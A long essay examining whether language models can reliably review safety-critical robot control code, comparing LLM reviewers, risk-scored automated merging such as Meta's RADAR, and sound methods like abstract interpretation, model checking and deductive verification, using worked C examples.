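# Can language models be trusted as reviewers of safety-critical robotics code?

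## What a review of robot control code has to catch

A robot's control program reads its sensors and sends commands to its motors many times a second. Engineers write much of this software in C and C++, which run fast and give direct access to hardware but do little checking while a program is running. A single overlooked fault can swing a robot's arm into the person servicing it. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace-safety regulator's technical manual, lists unexpected movements and unexpected program changes among the causes of contact injuries.

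In a code review, someone other than the author checks a program, or a change to one, for faults before it runs. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now also read code and comment on it within minutes. Whether a robot's builders should rely on those comments depends on which faults the review has to find and on who or what is already looking for them.

### The parts of the program

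Robot control code centres on the control loop, which repeats at a fixed rate. *Getting Started*, the introduction to the open-source robot hardware framework ros2_control, describes a typical loop. Each cycle reads the sensors and joint positions, updates every active controller, and writes the results back to the hardware. A controller here is a function that compares a measured value with the wanted one and calculates a correction. The loop's timing matters as much as its arithmetic. ROS's *Controller Manager* advises keeping jitter, the variation in cycle length, as low as possible, and the loop's main thread tries to get real-time priority from the operating system. A thread is one strand of a running program; several can run at once and share the same memory.

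Some events cannot wait for the next cycle. When a limit switch closes, the hardware can interrupt the processor, which pauses the main program, runs a short function called an interrupt handler, and then resumes the program. The handler often shares variables with the main program and can run at almost any point in it. For this reason, *Who's afraid of a big bad optimizing compiler?* (McKenney, 2019) treats code with interrupts as concurrent even if it has only one thread.

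Larger robots split the work among separate programs that exchange messages. These programs are called nodes in ROS 2, version 2 of the widely used Robot Operating System. Nodes publish messages on named topics, and each message triggers a function, the callback, in every node that subscribes to its topic. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 121 faults in the interactions between components, drawn from ten open-source ROS projects. Eight were caused by mismatched names, which kept data from reaching the node waiting for it. The paper also cites a case in which a cancel request from the user interface crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving after it had hit an obstacle.

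A safety stop should not depend on control code alone. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. The section *Robot stopping functions* in an ABB safety manual describes dedicated safety inputs for both, so a sensor that detects a person can halt the arm directly. This is a good second line of defence, but the ordinary control code still needs review because it determines how fast the arm is moving when the stop is triggered. The safety controller generally runs its own code, which needs review too.

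### One routine with three faults

In this invented example, a routine controls a small robot in a fenced area. The robot should stand still while the gate is open and for two seconds after it closes. It should slow to 250 millimetres per second when a person is within 1.5 metres, and stop permanently when someone presses the stop button.

```c
#include <stdbool.h>

bool stop = false;      /* the button thread sets this to true */

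void drive(int speed)   /* speeds in mm/s, times in ms */
{
    int resume = 0;     /* stand still until this time */

    while (!stop) {
        int now = clock_ms();
        int v = speed;

        if (now + 2000 < now)      /* clock about to wrap: shut down */
            break;
        if (gate_open())
            resume = now + 2000;
        if (now < resume)
            v = 0;
        if (scanner_distance() < 1.5 && v > 250)   /* person near */
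            v = 250;

        set_motor_speed(v);
        wait_for_next_cycle();
    }
    set_motor_speed(0);
}
```

On most current processors, an `int` holds numbers up to 2,147,483,647. A clock that counts milliseconds reaches that limit in just under 25 days, then jumps to its most negative value. The programmer wanted to shut the robot down shortly before this happens, so the code adds 2,000 to the time and checks whether the sum is smaller than `now`, as it would be if it had wrapped round to a negative number.

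Signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour, which means that the C or C++ standard does not define the result and the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) may assume it never happens. CMU SEI's *CC. Undefined Behavior* reproduces the current C standard's annex of well over a hundred such operations, where overflow comes under the entry on exceptional conditions in an expression. If `now + 2000` never overflows, it is always larger than `now`, so the test is always false and the compiler may delete both the test and the `break` that depends on it.

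In the bug report *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away* (2007), a programmer complained that GCC, a leading C compiler, had removed a security check in this way. A developer replied that the C standard explicitly makes signed overflow undefined, and closed the report as a duplicate. According to GNU's *Signed Overflow Examples*, programs that relied on wraparound used to work because compilers traditionally preserved that behavior, but programs can no longer count on this.

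The robot would most likely do something puzzling but harmless. The clock jumps to a large negative number, `resume` is now weeks in the future, and the robot stands still until somebody restarts it or happens to open the gate. But if someone opens the gate in the last two seconds before the jump, the sum stored in `resume` overflows as well, usually to a negative number, and the robot skips its pause. It can then set off while the person is still in the gateway. Depending on how the compiler has translated the next test, it may even drive with the gate open.

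An afternoon of testing will not reach day 25, and even a test that sets the clock forward can miss the fault. Svoboda points out in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the C standards committee, that such faults often stay hidden at the lower optimisation settings programmers use during development. The reviewer has to know that the compiler is free to remove a check that looks sensible.

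The stop flag fails differently, because one thread writes `stop` while another reads it without synchronisation. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes to it (University of Washington, *Race Conditions and Deadlock*). In C and C++ a data race is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may translate the loop as if no other thread existed. If the compiler has access to the bodies of all the functions that the loop calls, and none of them changes `stop`, the compiled code may read the flag only once, before the loop starts. Microsoft's *Why does the compiler turn my conditional loop into an infinite one?* (2018) describes a customer's program that failed this way. The compiled code loaded a shared pointer into a register once and then compared that old value forever.

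In `drive`, pressing the button sets `stop` to true, but the robot keeps moving. With the clock test deleted too, the compiled loop has no exit. The same source may still work for years if one of the called functions is in a library whose code is not available to the compiler. The compiler then has to allow for the library changing `stop`, so it rereads the flag in every cycle. If someone later turns on whole-program optimisation, the stop button can fail even though the code under review has not changed.

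Declaring `stop` as an atomic variable, which threads can safely share, prevents the data race but not every timing fault. For example, the button thread might set `stop` and send speed zero to the motors just after `drive` has tested the flag and found it false. `drive` then finishes its cycle and sends the old speed after the zero, so the robot begins to stop, starts again, and runs until the next test. This is a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the order or timing of events, and it occurs here without a data race. At one metre per second and ten milliseconds per cycle, the robot travels an extra centimetre. Whether that is too far depends on the specification.

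Programmers confuse the two terms constantly. Netzer and Miller, in *What Are Race Conditions?*, already complained of how little agreement the literature showed. The clearest demonstration I know of in print would be too long to retell, but

 the core of *Race Condition vs. Data Race*, from John Regehr's blog, is short: a bank transfer that locks each of its steps separately has no data race and can still lose money, because other threads act between the steps. The difference matters to a reviewer. A tool can find data races by watching memory accesses, with no idea of what the program is for. To find a race condition, somebody has to know what must stay true while the program runs. In one of the faults that Chen and colleagues collected, a node freed the memory of an old map in one callback while a second callback, handling a laser scan, was about to read it. The node crashed. Twelve of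 their 121 faults were failures of synchronisation.

Suppose that, according to its manual, the scanner reports distances in millimetres, but `drive` compares them with 1.5. The condition then holds only for a person within 1.5 millimetres, and the robot passes anyone farther away at full speed. This is a logic error, meaning that the code is legal in its language but does something other than what the robot should do. Turning off every optimisation would not fix it. The same line would be correct if the scanner reported metres, so a reviewer cannot tell from `drive` alone whether it is wrong. Chen and colleagues describe similar errors in real code. The author of one steering controller had implemented a position command as a velocity command, against the documentation, and another controller computed its turning speed with the wrong sign.

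### Who looks for these faults now

Human reviewers can in principle find all of them, because they can open the scanner's manual or ask the colleague who wrote the button thread. But they get tired, and few know the C standard's annex by heart.

Coding rules restrict what programmers may write. The best known come from MISRA, originally the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, which publishes guidelines for C and C++ in critical systems. MISRA launched its C rules in 1998, and the rail, aerospace, military and medical industries have since adopted them. The 2004 edition replaced general rules about undefined behaviour with specific ones and made a checking tool mandatory. Flaherty reports in *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* that specific rules for multithreading and atomic types arrived only with the 2023 edition, which the 2025 edition updates. The current C++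 set has 179 guidelines, according to SonarSource's *MISRA C compliance*. Rules like these can help a programmer avoid the overflow and the unprotected flag, but they don't address the scanner's unit.

Companies usually check such rules with a static analyser, a program that examines code for faults without running it. Many analysers also look for other faults. A few are sound, meaning that if they report code to be free of a certain kind of fault, it is, provided their stated assumptions hold.

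Tests run the code and check that it does what it should, and simulation does this with a simulated robot. ROS's *Controller Manager* recommends testing fallback controllers, which take over when another controller fails, in simulation before trying them on hardware. But a simulation relies on its builder's assumptions. If the simulated scanner reports metres, `drive` slows down correctly for every simulated person, even if the real scanner reports a different unit.

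Formal verification is the most rigorous method. Engineers specify mathematically what the code must do, then prove that the code, or a model of it, does so. The proof only shows that the specification is met, so if the specification and the code both have a distance in the same wrong unit, the proof will not reveal the error.

### Misses and false alarms

Any of these reviewers can make two kinds of error. A miss is a real fault that the reviewer fails to report or wrongly dismisses. A false alarm is a report of a fault that does not exist. In a made-up example, a program has 200 functions, ten of them with a fault, and a reviewer gives a verdict on each function.

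| | Reviewer reports a fault | Reviewer reports nothing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Function has a fault | 8 found | 2 misses | 10 |
| Function has no fault | 19 false alarms | 171 correctly passed | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

The reviewer checked 200 functions and found eight of the ten faulty ones, so its recall, the share of faults found, is 80 per cent. It raised a false alarm on only one in ten of the 190 sound functions, but sound functions are so much more common that 19 of its 27 reports are wrong. Its precision, the share of reports that are right, is therefore only about 30 per cent. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a reviewer that never reported anything would score 95 per cent while missing every fault. This reviewer scored 89.5 per cent, with correct verdicts on 179 functions.

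A study that scores verdicts function by function can also overcount the faults a reviewer finds. A reviewer might flag `drive` because the number 2000 appears twice without a name, and not mention overflow. The study would count this as a fault found, although the reviewer's comment would not make the robot any safer.

### What "trust" can mean

People who ask whether they can trust a model's review may have different arrangements in mind. The least demanding is to add the model as an extra reviewer and keep every existing check. The problems it misses then leave the team no worse off than before, provided the human reviewers don't read less carefully because the model has also reviewed the code. False alarms take up time, and enough of them will lead people to ignore the model's reports.

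If the model replaces a human reviewer, the faults it misses must be compared with those the reviewer would have missed. An average is not enough for this comparison, because a model that finds more faults overall but misses wrong units that the reviewer used to catch may leave the robot more dangerous.

A manufacturer might also cite the model's verdict as safety evidence, telling an assessor that the code is free of some class of fault because the model found none. In the table, two of the 173 functions that drew no report have faults. To support that claim, the manufacturer would need to know how many faulty functions the model misses in similar code, or have a convincing upper limit on that number. Safety standards address this through tool qualification, which means gathering evidence that a development tool can be relied on for a stated use.

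Published evidence often doesn't test the review of robot code directly. Much of it comes from general software, where nothing moves and units rarely matter. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a Claude model that blamed a crash in a Python tool on a recursive function and submitted a long rewrite. The function was correct, and the crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the file system could not distinguish. The rewrite stopped the crash but also emptied the tool's output, as the unit tests soon revealed. This is a single false alarm, so it can't establish a rate for robot code. In the same article, three leading models of late 2025 translated a C function that adds one to an integer into Python, and none mentioned that overflow is undefined in C and does not arise in Python. That omission is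 closer to the clock fault in `drive`, but the models had been asked only to translate the function, not to look for faults.

Other studies test warning triage, in which a model decides which of a static analyser's warnings are real faults. The analyser has already identified the line, so even very good results don't show how well the model would find faults that drew no warning, such as the one involving the scanner's unit.

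In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five chatbots for checksum code that fully complied with MISRA C++. A static analyser found between 13 and 67 violations in each answer. All five could correct an individual violation once Umer pointed it out, but this is weak evidence that they can review code, because a reviewer has to find the violations first. The study also used the 2008 version of the rules and models well behind current ones, including GPT-4o.

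Studies of model-written code need the same care. *Mitigating Risks to Dependability from Vibe-Coding C for Embedded Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that models did poorly on programming tasks that handle memory directly, and that existing benchmarks understated the difficulty because they contained too few realistic C problems. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate a model's ability as a reviewer too. The poor results on memory tasks are weaker evidence about review, because a model may well write a bad pointer expression and still spot the same mistake in someone else's code, as people do.

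## The case for giving language models a share of the review

People who want language models to do some of the review usually argue that there are too few reviewers. According to the essay *Agentic Code Review*, review once kept up without anyone planning for it because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Coding agents, language models that write and run code largely on their own, now produce code faster than reviewers can read it, turning out a thousand lines in moments.

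*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. Robotics has the same problem and fewer reviewers. In a single week, the ROS 2 core team received nearly 50 AI-generated changes that were not marked as such, and it asked for volunteers to review for two hours a week (*ROS News for the week of July 13th, 2026*, 2026). A maintainer of Nav2, the ROS 2 navigation software, complained of changes that look reasonable but take hours of careful work to check (Steve, in *Poll on thoughts of AI bots / copy+paste jobs in repository interactions*).

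A model can at least read every line of every change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a tool that runs several agents on each change, takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. After Anthropic began using it on its own code, the share of changes that received a substantive comment rose from 16 to 54 per cent. Anthropic sells the tool, and more comments may not mean fewer faults, but the increase suggests that many changes had been getting only a quick look.

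Supporters also expect a model to comment on what the code is meant to do. A model can use clues from names, comments and neighbouring functions, while a static analyser needs a written rule. In `drive`, the comment "person near" is next to the number 1.5. A model that also had the scanner's manual could check whether the distance is in metres.

### An extra reader

In the modest version of this view, the model is an additional reader whose findings people check. The storaged project, which maintains software for managing disks on Linux, tried this on about 100,000 lines of existing C. Its developers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find bugs, fixed what it found, and asked again until new runs found almost no real bugs. A developer confirmed each finding before anyone changed the code, and a second developer reviewed each fix. They fixed more than 200 problems. The largest group, 41, were failures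 to release resources such as memory, mostly in code that runs only after an error. Robot controllers also contain a lot of such code, and tests seldom reach it.

The developers then tried the model on two security holes they already knew about. Two functions carried out privileged operations without checking whether the user was allowed to request them, and two experienced developers had missed this in the original review. The model missed it too in two general reviews. On the third run, when the developers asked it to look for security problems, it found both holes and pointed out that other functions in the same file did make the check. Its comment concerned intent, since the faulty functions broke no rule of C. But the developers knew what they were looking for when they changed the request.

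Sashiko, a system that uses language models to review changes to the Linux kernel, found 53.6 per cent of the bugs in a set drawn from 1,000 recent fixes. Its developer, Roman Gushchin, points out that human reviewers had missed every bug in the set (*The Sashiko patch-review system*). This is a strong argument for using a language model as an extra reviewer, but it doesn't show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers. The set leaves out every bug that humans caught, and nobody knows how many of those Sashiko would have missed.

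A language model reviewer also makes work for the people who check its comments. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a disagreement among kernel developers about whether the benefit justifies that work. Andrew Morton wants to make Sashiko compulsory for memory-management changes and cites a hit rate of about 60 per cent. Lorenzo Stoakes objects that this figure counts reviews rather than comments. A review with one real bug and four false alarms would count as a hit, but a maintainer would still have to work through all five comments.

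*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered questions about using AI for review, 78 per cent thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, yet people who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume. Perhaps the most overloaded reviewers were the most likely to turn to AI. More worrying for robot builders, 46 per cent said that after relying on AI, they feared at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

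### Changes that go in without a human reader

The strong version of this proposal lets some changes be merged without human review. A few companies want this for every change. Newman and colleagues quote instructions from the software firm StrongDM that forbid human review. The more careful version is to sort changes by risk and have people review the dangerous ones. Uber already estimates the risk of each change to show reviewers where to look harder, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Meta also uses such an estimate to decide which changes need no reviewer.

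*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), as a funnel. A proposed change, which Meta calls a "diff", goes to a human reviewer if it fails at any stage.

RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible, which depends on where it came from. Some changes come from fixed scripts that engineers have approved once, and these skip the later model review. Others come from "runbooks", instructions that tell an AI agent how to do one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes have caused no production incident in the past 60 days and engineers have rarely reverted or rejected them. Human authors need a suitable role and a link to a team that is on call when things break. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial-reporting law and code that requires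 additional reviews.

Simple static checks follow, covering things like file paths and forbidden phrases. They do far less than a static analyser that searches for overflow or data races.

The next check is the Diff Risk Score, a learned estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident. By default, a change written by a human must rank among the safest 5 per cent. The usual limit for AI-generated changes is the safest 20 per cent, or 50 per cent for runbooks with a good record, though one part of Meta effectively skips the score for automated changes. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) shows how a language model can produce such a score. The model, trained on past changes, must answer 0 or 1 when asked whether a change could cause an outage. Software then converts the model's internal scores for the two answers into a single number, so engineers can tighten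 or loosen the limit without retraining the model.

A language model then reads the code itself. It sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as added logging or dead-code removal, or flags a risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. Approval requires a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and no risk flags. The last stage runs deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same code. Adams and colleagues don't list these checks, but they require human-written changes to have acceptable results from the automated builds and tests.

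Approved changes from automated sources wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. Human authors whose changes pass can merge them into the shared code immediately and have a colleague review them afterwards. Changes that pass a stricter final check can skip the colleague's review.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 into the shared code. Engineers reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth as high. Meta also relaxed a limit from the safest 25 per cent to the safest 50 per cent and saw no loss of safety. But the paper gives the two rates only for the whole period, so readers can't tell whether they rose after Meta relaxed the limit.

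### Easy changes and good reviews

RADAR's record would still look good if its language model approved every change that reached it, because the earlier stages filter out the changes most likely to cause trouble.

An earlier Meta paper, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), gives some idea of how well models can rank code changes by risk, with no automated reviewer involved. When a simple statistical model ranked the changes, the riskier half contained 84.6 per cent of those that went on to cause severe faults, about five and a half times as many as the safer half. The best language model in the study caught about 1.05 times as many at the same cut-off, which raises that ratio to roughly eight.

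RADAR's fiftyfold difference is larger, but RADAR's limits are often stricter, and it favours routine jobs with a clean history. The model's review may account for some of the remaining difference, but we can't tell how much from these figures. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random and that their comparison is not a causal estimate. To measure the effect of the model's review, Meta could take changes that have passed all the earlier stages, send a random half to human reviewers instead of the model, and count the faults in both halves.

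The paper gives both rates as shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the more than a third that it rejected. If the rejected changes were never merged, they could not have caused incidents, so counting them makes the rate look lower than it was. Excluding them would, in the worst case, change one fiftieth to about one thirty-first, which is still low.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested more directly whether a model could replace a human reader. They gave review agents changes that had introduced bugs, later confirmed by people, without telling the agents there was anything to find. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9 per cent of cases. The rate for a model from five months earlier was 47.7 per cent, so performance is improving fast. But results were worse for large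 changes and for bugs that depend on distant parts of the code, and they dropped sharply on a company's private code. The test covered five programming languages, but not C or C++.

The company that He and colleagues studied has already moved much of its review from people to software. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Reverts did not become more common. He and colleagues also found no increase in bug fixes within 7 and 14 days of AI-written changes, though both periods are shorter than the almost 25 days that the clock fault in `drive` takes to appear.

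A web company can tolerate missing some risky changes because it can undo them. Meta releases changes to its services in steps, watches for trouble, and rolls back quickly. A robot maker can also proceed in steps, from simulation to a fenced cell to reduced speed, and can reinstall the old software after a failure, but it can't undo an injury. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a risk model at Amazon's Prime Video that caught 78.8 per cent of the risky changes in a test on past data. About 5 per cent of changes there cause incidents, so of 1,000 changes, 50 would be risky and the model would miss about 11 of them. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a video service, since the alternative was to block every change during big live events.

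Training a risk score also requires a record of past failures. Meta has a long record of outages, but a robot maker should have very few injuries to learn from. It could train the score on near misses or emergency stops instead, if someone recorded them and traced them to the code responsible.

### Code of low consequence in a robot

Supporters of the strong version can reasonably reply that a robot project also contains log viewers, documentation, packaging scripts and dashboards. If a model reviewed these on its own, the few people who understand the control loop would have more time to read it.

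It is hard to tell which code this is. RADAR's model classifies added logging as a safe kind of change, which it usually is on a web server. Inside `drive`, a logging call that waits for a slow disk can make the loop miss its next cycle. If the call writes past the end of its buffer, which is undefined behaviour in C, it may overwrite `stop`. A robot builder therefore has to sort code by what it can affect while running, even when the change looks harmless.

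The safest arrangement is to run low-consequence code on a separate computer that receives data from the controller and can't send it commands. A separate process on the same computer gives weaker but useful protection, because the operating system can keep it out of the controller's memory, though it may still compete with the controller for processor time. Splitting a robot's software into ROS 2 nodes doesn't by itself isolate that code, because several nodes can share one process, and by default a dashboard node can publish on the topic that carries motor commands.

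Some projects already have rules that would help. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, has guidelines for AI contributions that forbid core components from depending on optional ones, so the base system must compile with the optional features switched off. Reviewers can then tell which features the core can do without. But an optional feature that is compiled in may run beside the flight code and share its memory, so the rule doesn't show that the feature is harmless.

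Shared code also needs care. A function that converts millimetres to metres might be used by both a log viewer and the code that sets the speed limit. The build system can list every program that uses a given file, and a team could treat any file that ends up in the control program as control code. This fixed rule is better than asking a model to judge which code a change affects, because Yang and colleagues found that review agents were weak at tracing distant connections. Tests need the same protection, because a weakened test can let a dangerous change through. RADAR bars runbooks with "test" in their names from landing changes without a human.

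The list that separates the two kinds of code then becomes safety-critical, and a person has to review every change to it. This division might save a good deal of reading for a warehouse fleet with a large web dashboard, but none for a small arm whose whole program runs in one memory on one chip. A model can still serve as an extra reader of the code that people must review, on terms like those of another open-source autopilot, PX4. Its policy *AI Coding Assistants* allows AI-assisted review if the reviewer labels it, and never passes responsibility for safety to the tool.

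## The case for relying on analysis that can prove faults absent

Some engineers would accept a language model's comments as advice but never as evidence that a robot's code is safe. They want that evidence to come from methods with explicit guarantees, so that an assessor can see which faults a method has ruled out and under what assumptions. Even a model that rarely erred would not satisfy them, because they treat dismissing a fault differently from reporting one.

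To show that a fault is real, a reviewer needs only one execution in which it happens. To dismiss it, the reviewer has to rule out every execution. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, give an example from an Android audio driver. A simplified version looks like this:

```c
int items[16];

void store(const long *value)    /* value[0] comes from the user */
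{
    if (value[0] > 16)
        return;
    int n = value[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        items[i] = value[i];
}
```

A static analyser correctly warned that the last line could write past the end of `items`. The guard rejects any `value[0]` above 16 but lets negative values through. `value[0]` is a 64-bit number, and the next line copies it into a 32-bit `int`, which keeps only the lower half of the bits. If a user sends −4,294,967,279, `n` becomes 17 and the loop writes to `items[16]`. Most readers would call the warning a false alarm, because the guard appears to stop `i` at 15, the last valid position.

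Both a filter based on a language model and a manual review had missed this bug, so the argument applies to people too. A colleague can check a report of the bug by running the code with the number that triggers it, but someone who declares the code safe can only offer an explanation, which may be fluent and still leave out that number.

### Following all values at once

Abstract interpretation runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. The table shows the ranges in `store` with the original guard and with one that also rejects negative numbers.

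| Point in the program | Original guard | Guard that also rejects negatives |
|---|---|---|
| `value[0]` on entry | any 64-bit number | any 64-bit number |
| `value[0]` after the guard | −2⁶³ to 16 | 0 to 16 |
| `n` after the copy | any 32-bit number | 0 to 16 |
| `i` inside the loop | 1 to 2,147,483,646 | 1 to 15 |
| Write to `items[i]` | alarm | always within bounds |

The analyser starts with `i` equal to 1, adds the values that another pass could produce, and enlarges the range until a further pass would add nothing, so it doesn't have to run the loop two billion times. The range may include values that never occur, but it must include every value that can. With the repaired guard, the largest possible `i` is 15, so no input can push this write out of bounds.

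The same method finds the clock fault in `drive`. Since `clock_ms()` can return any `int`, the range of `now + 2000` extends to 2,147,485,647, which is 2,000 more than an `int` can hold. The analyser reports this overflow without anyone having to run the code for 25 days.

### What soundness means

When a sound analysis reports no faults, the code has none of the kinds the analysis checks for, provided its stated assumptions hold. It may still raise false alarms, and its guarantee does not cover other kinds of fault. For example, an analyser that proves every array access valid will not detect that the code uses the wrong unit for a scanner that reports millimetres.

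An analyser's assumptions can determine its result. Suppose someone configures the analyser for a processor with a 64-bit `int`. A negative number then stays negative when `store` copies `value[0]` into `n`, so the loop doesn't run. The analyser correctly reports that the original code is safe for that processor, but if the robot's `int` has 32 bits, the bug is still there. NIST, the US standards institute, mentions the size of an `int` as information a precise analyser needs. Analysers also make assumptions about compilers, library functions and threads. An analyser that assumed a single thread would treat `stop` in `drive` as permanently false.

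The best-known success of Astrée, an analyser specialised for control software, came in November 2003, when it proved the Airbus A340's primary flight-control program free of run-time errors, such as overflow and invalid memory access. The analysis covered 132,000 lines of C and took 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, treats such errors as a safety matter because the behaviour of a C program is undefined after one occurs. Flight-control software resembles a robot's control loop in that both run at fixed intervals. A ROS 2 application with many threads and libraries is much less regular, so the A340 result may not carry over to it.

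A tool can also have a bug that breaks its guarantee. NIST therefore ran a test in which a single incorrect finding was enough to disqualify an analyser. It compared 46,651 warnings with 19,142 known bug locations in its test programs. NIST concluded that Astrée and Frama-C, an open-source platform for analysing C, both met the criteria. The test also revealed thousands of mistakes in NIST's own list of known bugs. According to Frama-C's *SATE VI Workshop* (2019), at least four tools took part. However, the tools' makers helped to run them, and a robotics team without that help might choose worse settings.

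### Exploring every order of events

Timing faults call for a different method. A model checker takes a simplified model of a system, made up of states and the steps between them, and visits every state the model can reach. Take the race condition from `drive` in which the button thread sets an atomic `stop` flag and then sends speed zero itself. The requirement is that the motor stays off once the button thread has sent the zero. The whole model has nine states:

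| State | Next action of `drive` | Button thread so far | Motor | Next state |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | test the flag | nothing | on | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | send the old speed | nothing | on | 1 or 4 |
| 3 | test the flag | flag set | on | 5 or 6 |
| 4 | send the old speed | flag set | on | 3 or 7 |
| 5 | none, has ended | flag set | off | 8 |
| 6 | test the flag | flag set, zero sent | off | 8 |
| 7 | send the old speed | flag set, zero sent | off | 9 |
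| 8 | none, has ended | flag set, zero sent | off | none |
| 9 | test the flag | flag set, zero sent | on | 8 |

State 9 breaks the requirement. The checker reports the path to it (1, 2, 4, 7, 9), so a programmer can see which order of events causes the fault. If only `drive` can command the motor, the model shrinks to five states. After the button press, `drive` may send the old speed once more, but it always stops the robot the next time it checks the flag.

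*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to five robots with crossing routes. Timed Rebeca is a modelling language in which separate components exchange timed messages, much as ROS 2 nodes do. The model divides the floor into 50 by 50 cells and includes each robot's route planning, laser scans and rules for waiting or turning aside. The team checked whether robots could collide or get stuck, and whether all five could reach their targets.

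Three configurations met the requirements, with 15,747 to 20,554 states each, and one of these checks took 496 milliseconds. In three other configurations, the checker found a collision after 1,740 to 6,816 states. The team also wrote matching ROS 2 code and simulated each configuration five times. The three good configurations passed every run, while the three bad ones passed two, three and none. In the bad configuration that passed three times, all the robots had the same speed and waiting time, so they tended to arrive at crossings together. A developer who simulated it once could easily have missed the fault.

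The simulations are weaker evidence for the good configurations, since five runs can miss a rare collision. They also use the same algorithms and the same definition of a collision as the model, so their agreement with it shows little about how physical robots would behave.

Model checkers can also find delays inside a single node. A ROS 2 node has an executor, which picks the next callback to run. Up to the Dashing version, the executor checked for due timers after every callback. Later versions run a whole batch of waiting callbacks before checking the timers again. In *Pattern-Based Verification of ROS 2 Nodes using UPPAAL*, Dust, Gu and colleagues modelled both executors with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, and compared the results with real runs in which every callback took half a second. In one scenario, a timer's callback finished up to 0.8 seconds after the timer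 was due with the old executor, and up to 2.8 seconds after with the new one.

In another scenario, a timer fell due six times, but the new executor ran its callback only four times. A timer can have only one call waiting, so the executor skips any further calls. If the callback checked a stop button, the robot would miss two checks.

The model's longest delays matched the measured ones except for one timer under the old executor, where the model gave 1.0 seconds and the measured run gave 0.9. The timer and another callback could run in either order, and the measured run included only the order with the shorter delay, so 0.9 seconds was not the true limit.

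Shin (2026), in *Modeling and Verification of ROS 2 Callback Concurrency Using UPPAAL Model Checker*, models executors with several threads. The checks revealed callback starvation, in which a ready callback doesn't get its turn, and an unfair division of work between threads. To keep the number of states manageable, Shin caps how often each callback can change between waiting and ready, so the search is exhaustive only up to that cap.

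### Proving a function against its specification

In deductive verification, an engineer writes down what must be true when a function starts, the precondition, and what the function then guarantees, the postcondition. A tool turns the code and these conditions into mathematical statements and tries to prove them. For a loop it also needs an invariant, a statement that holds before every pass. This function finds the nearest obstacle in a set of scanner readings:

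```c
/* precondition:  n >= 1, and d holds n readings            */
/* postcondition: the result is no larger than any reading  */
int nearest(const int *d, int n)
{
    int m = d[0];
    /* invariant: 1 <= i <= n, and m is no larger
       than any of the first i readings */
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (d[i] < m)
            m = d[i];
    return m;
}
```

Before the first pass, `i` is 1 and `m` is the first reading, so the invariant holds. Each pass preserves it, because either the next reading is smaller than `m` and replaces it, or `m` is already no larger than that reading. The loop ends when `i` equals `n`, so the invariant then covers all the readings, as the postcondition requires. A test would check one set of readings, but this proof covers every set the precondition allows, whatever its length.

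In *Verifying the Mathematical Library of a UAV Autopilot with Frama-C* (2021), Pollien, Garion and colleagues used the method on Paparazzi, an open-source drone autopilot. Its library converts between mathematical descriptions of a drone's orientation. Deductive proof alone couldn't show that changing one field of a data structure left the rest of memory untouched. Adding value ranges from abstract interpretation let the team prove the integer functions free of run-time errors.

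For one conversion, Pollien and colleagues also proved that the result agrees with the textbook formula and is a valid rotation. The first attempt failed because the code multiplied a rounded value of √2 by itself where the formula has 2. They suggested writing 2 instead, which made the proof succeed and also reduces rounding errors in flight. But the proofs for floating-point functions treat the numbers as exact, so they don't rule out floating-point overflow or rounding errors.

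### Objections and replies

A proof can miss a fault if its specification is incomplete, as the one for `nearest` is. A function that always returned the most negative `int` would satisfy the postcondition, and a robot using it would always treat its path as blocked. The specification should also require the result to equal one of the readings. Trinh and colleagues describe one of their requirements as all robots eventually reaching their targets, but the formula they check requires only that this happen in at least one possible run. They rely on separate limits on collisions and failed rerouting to exclude the other outcomes.

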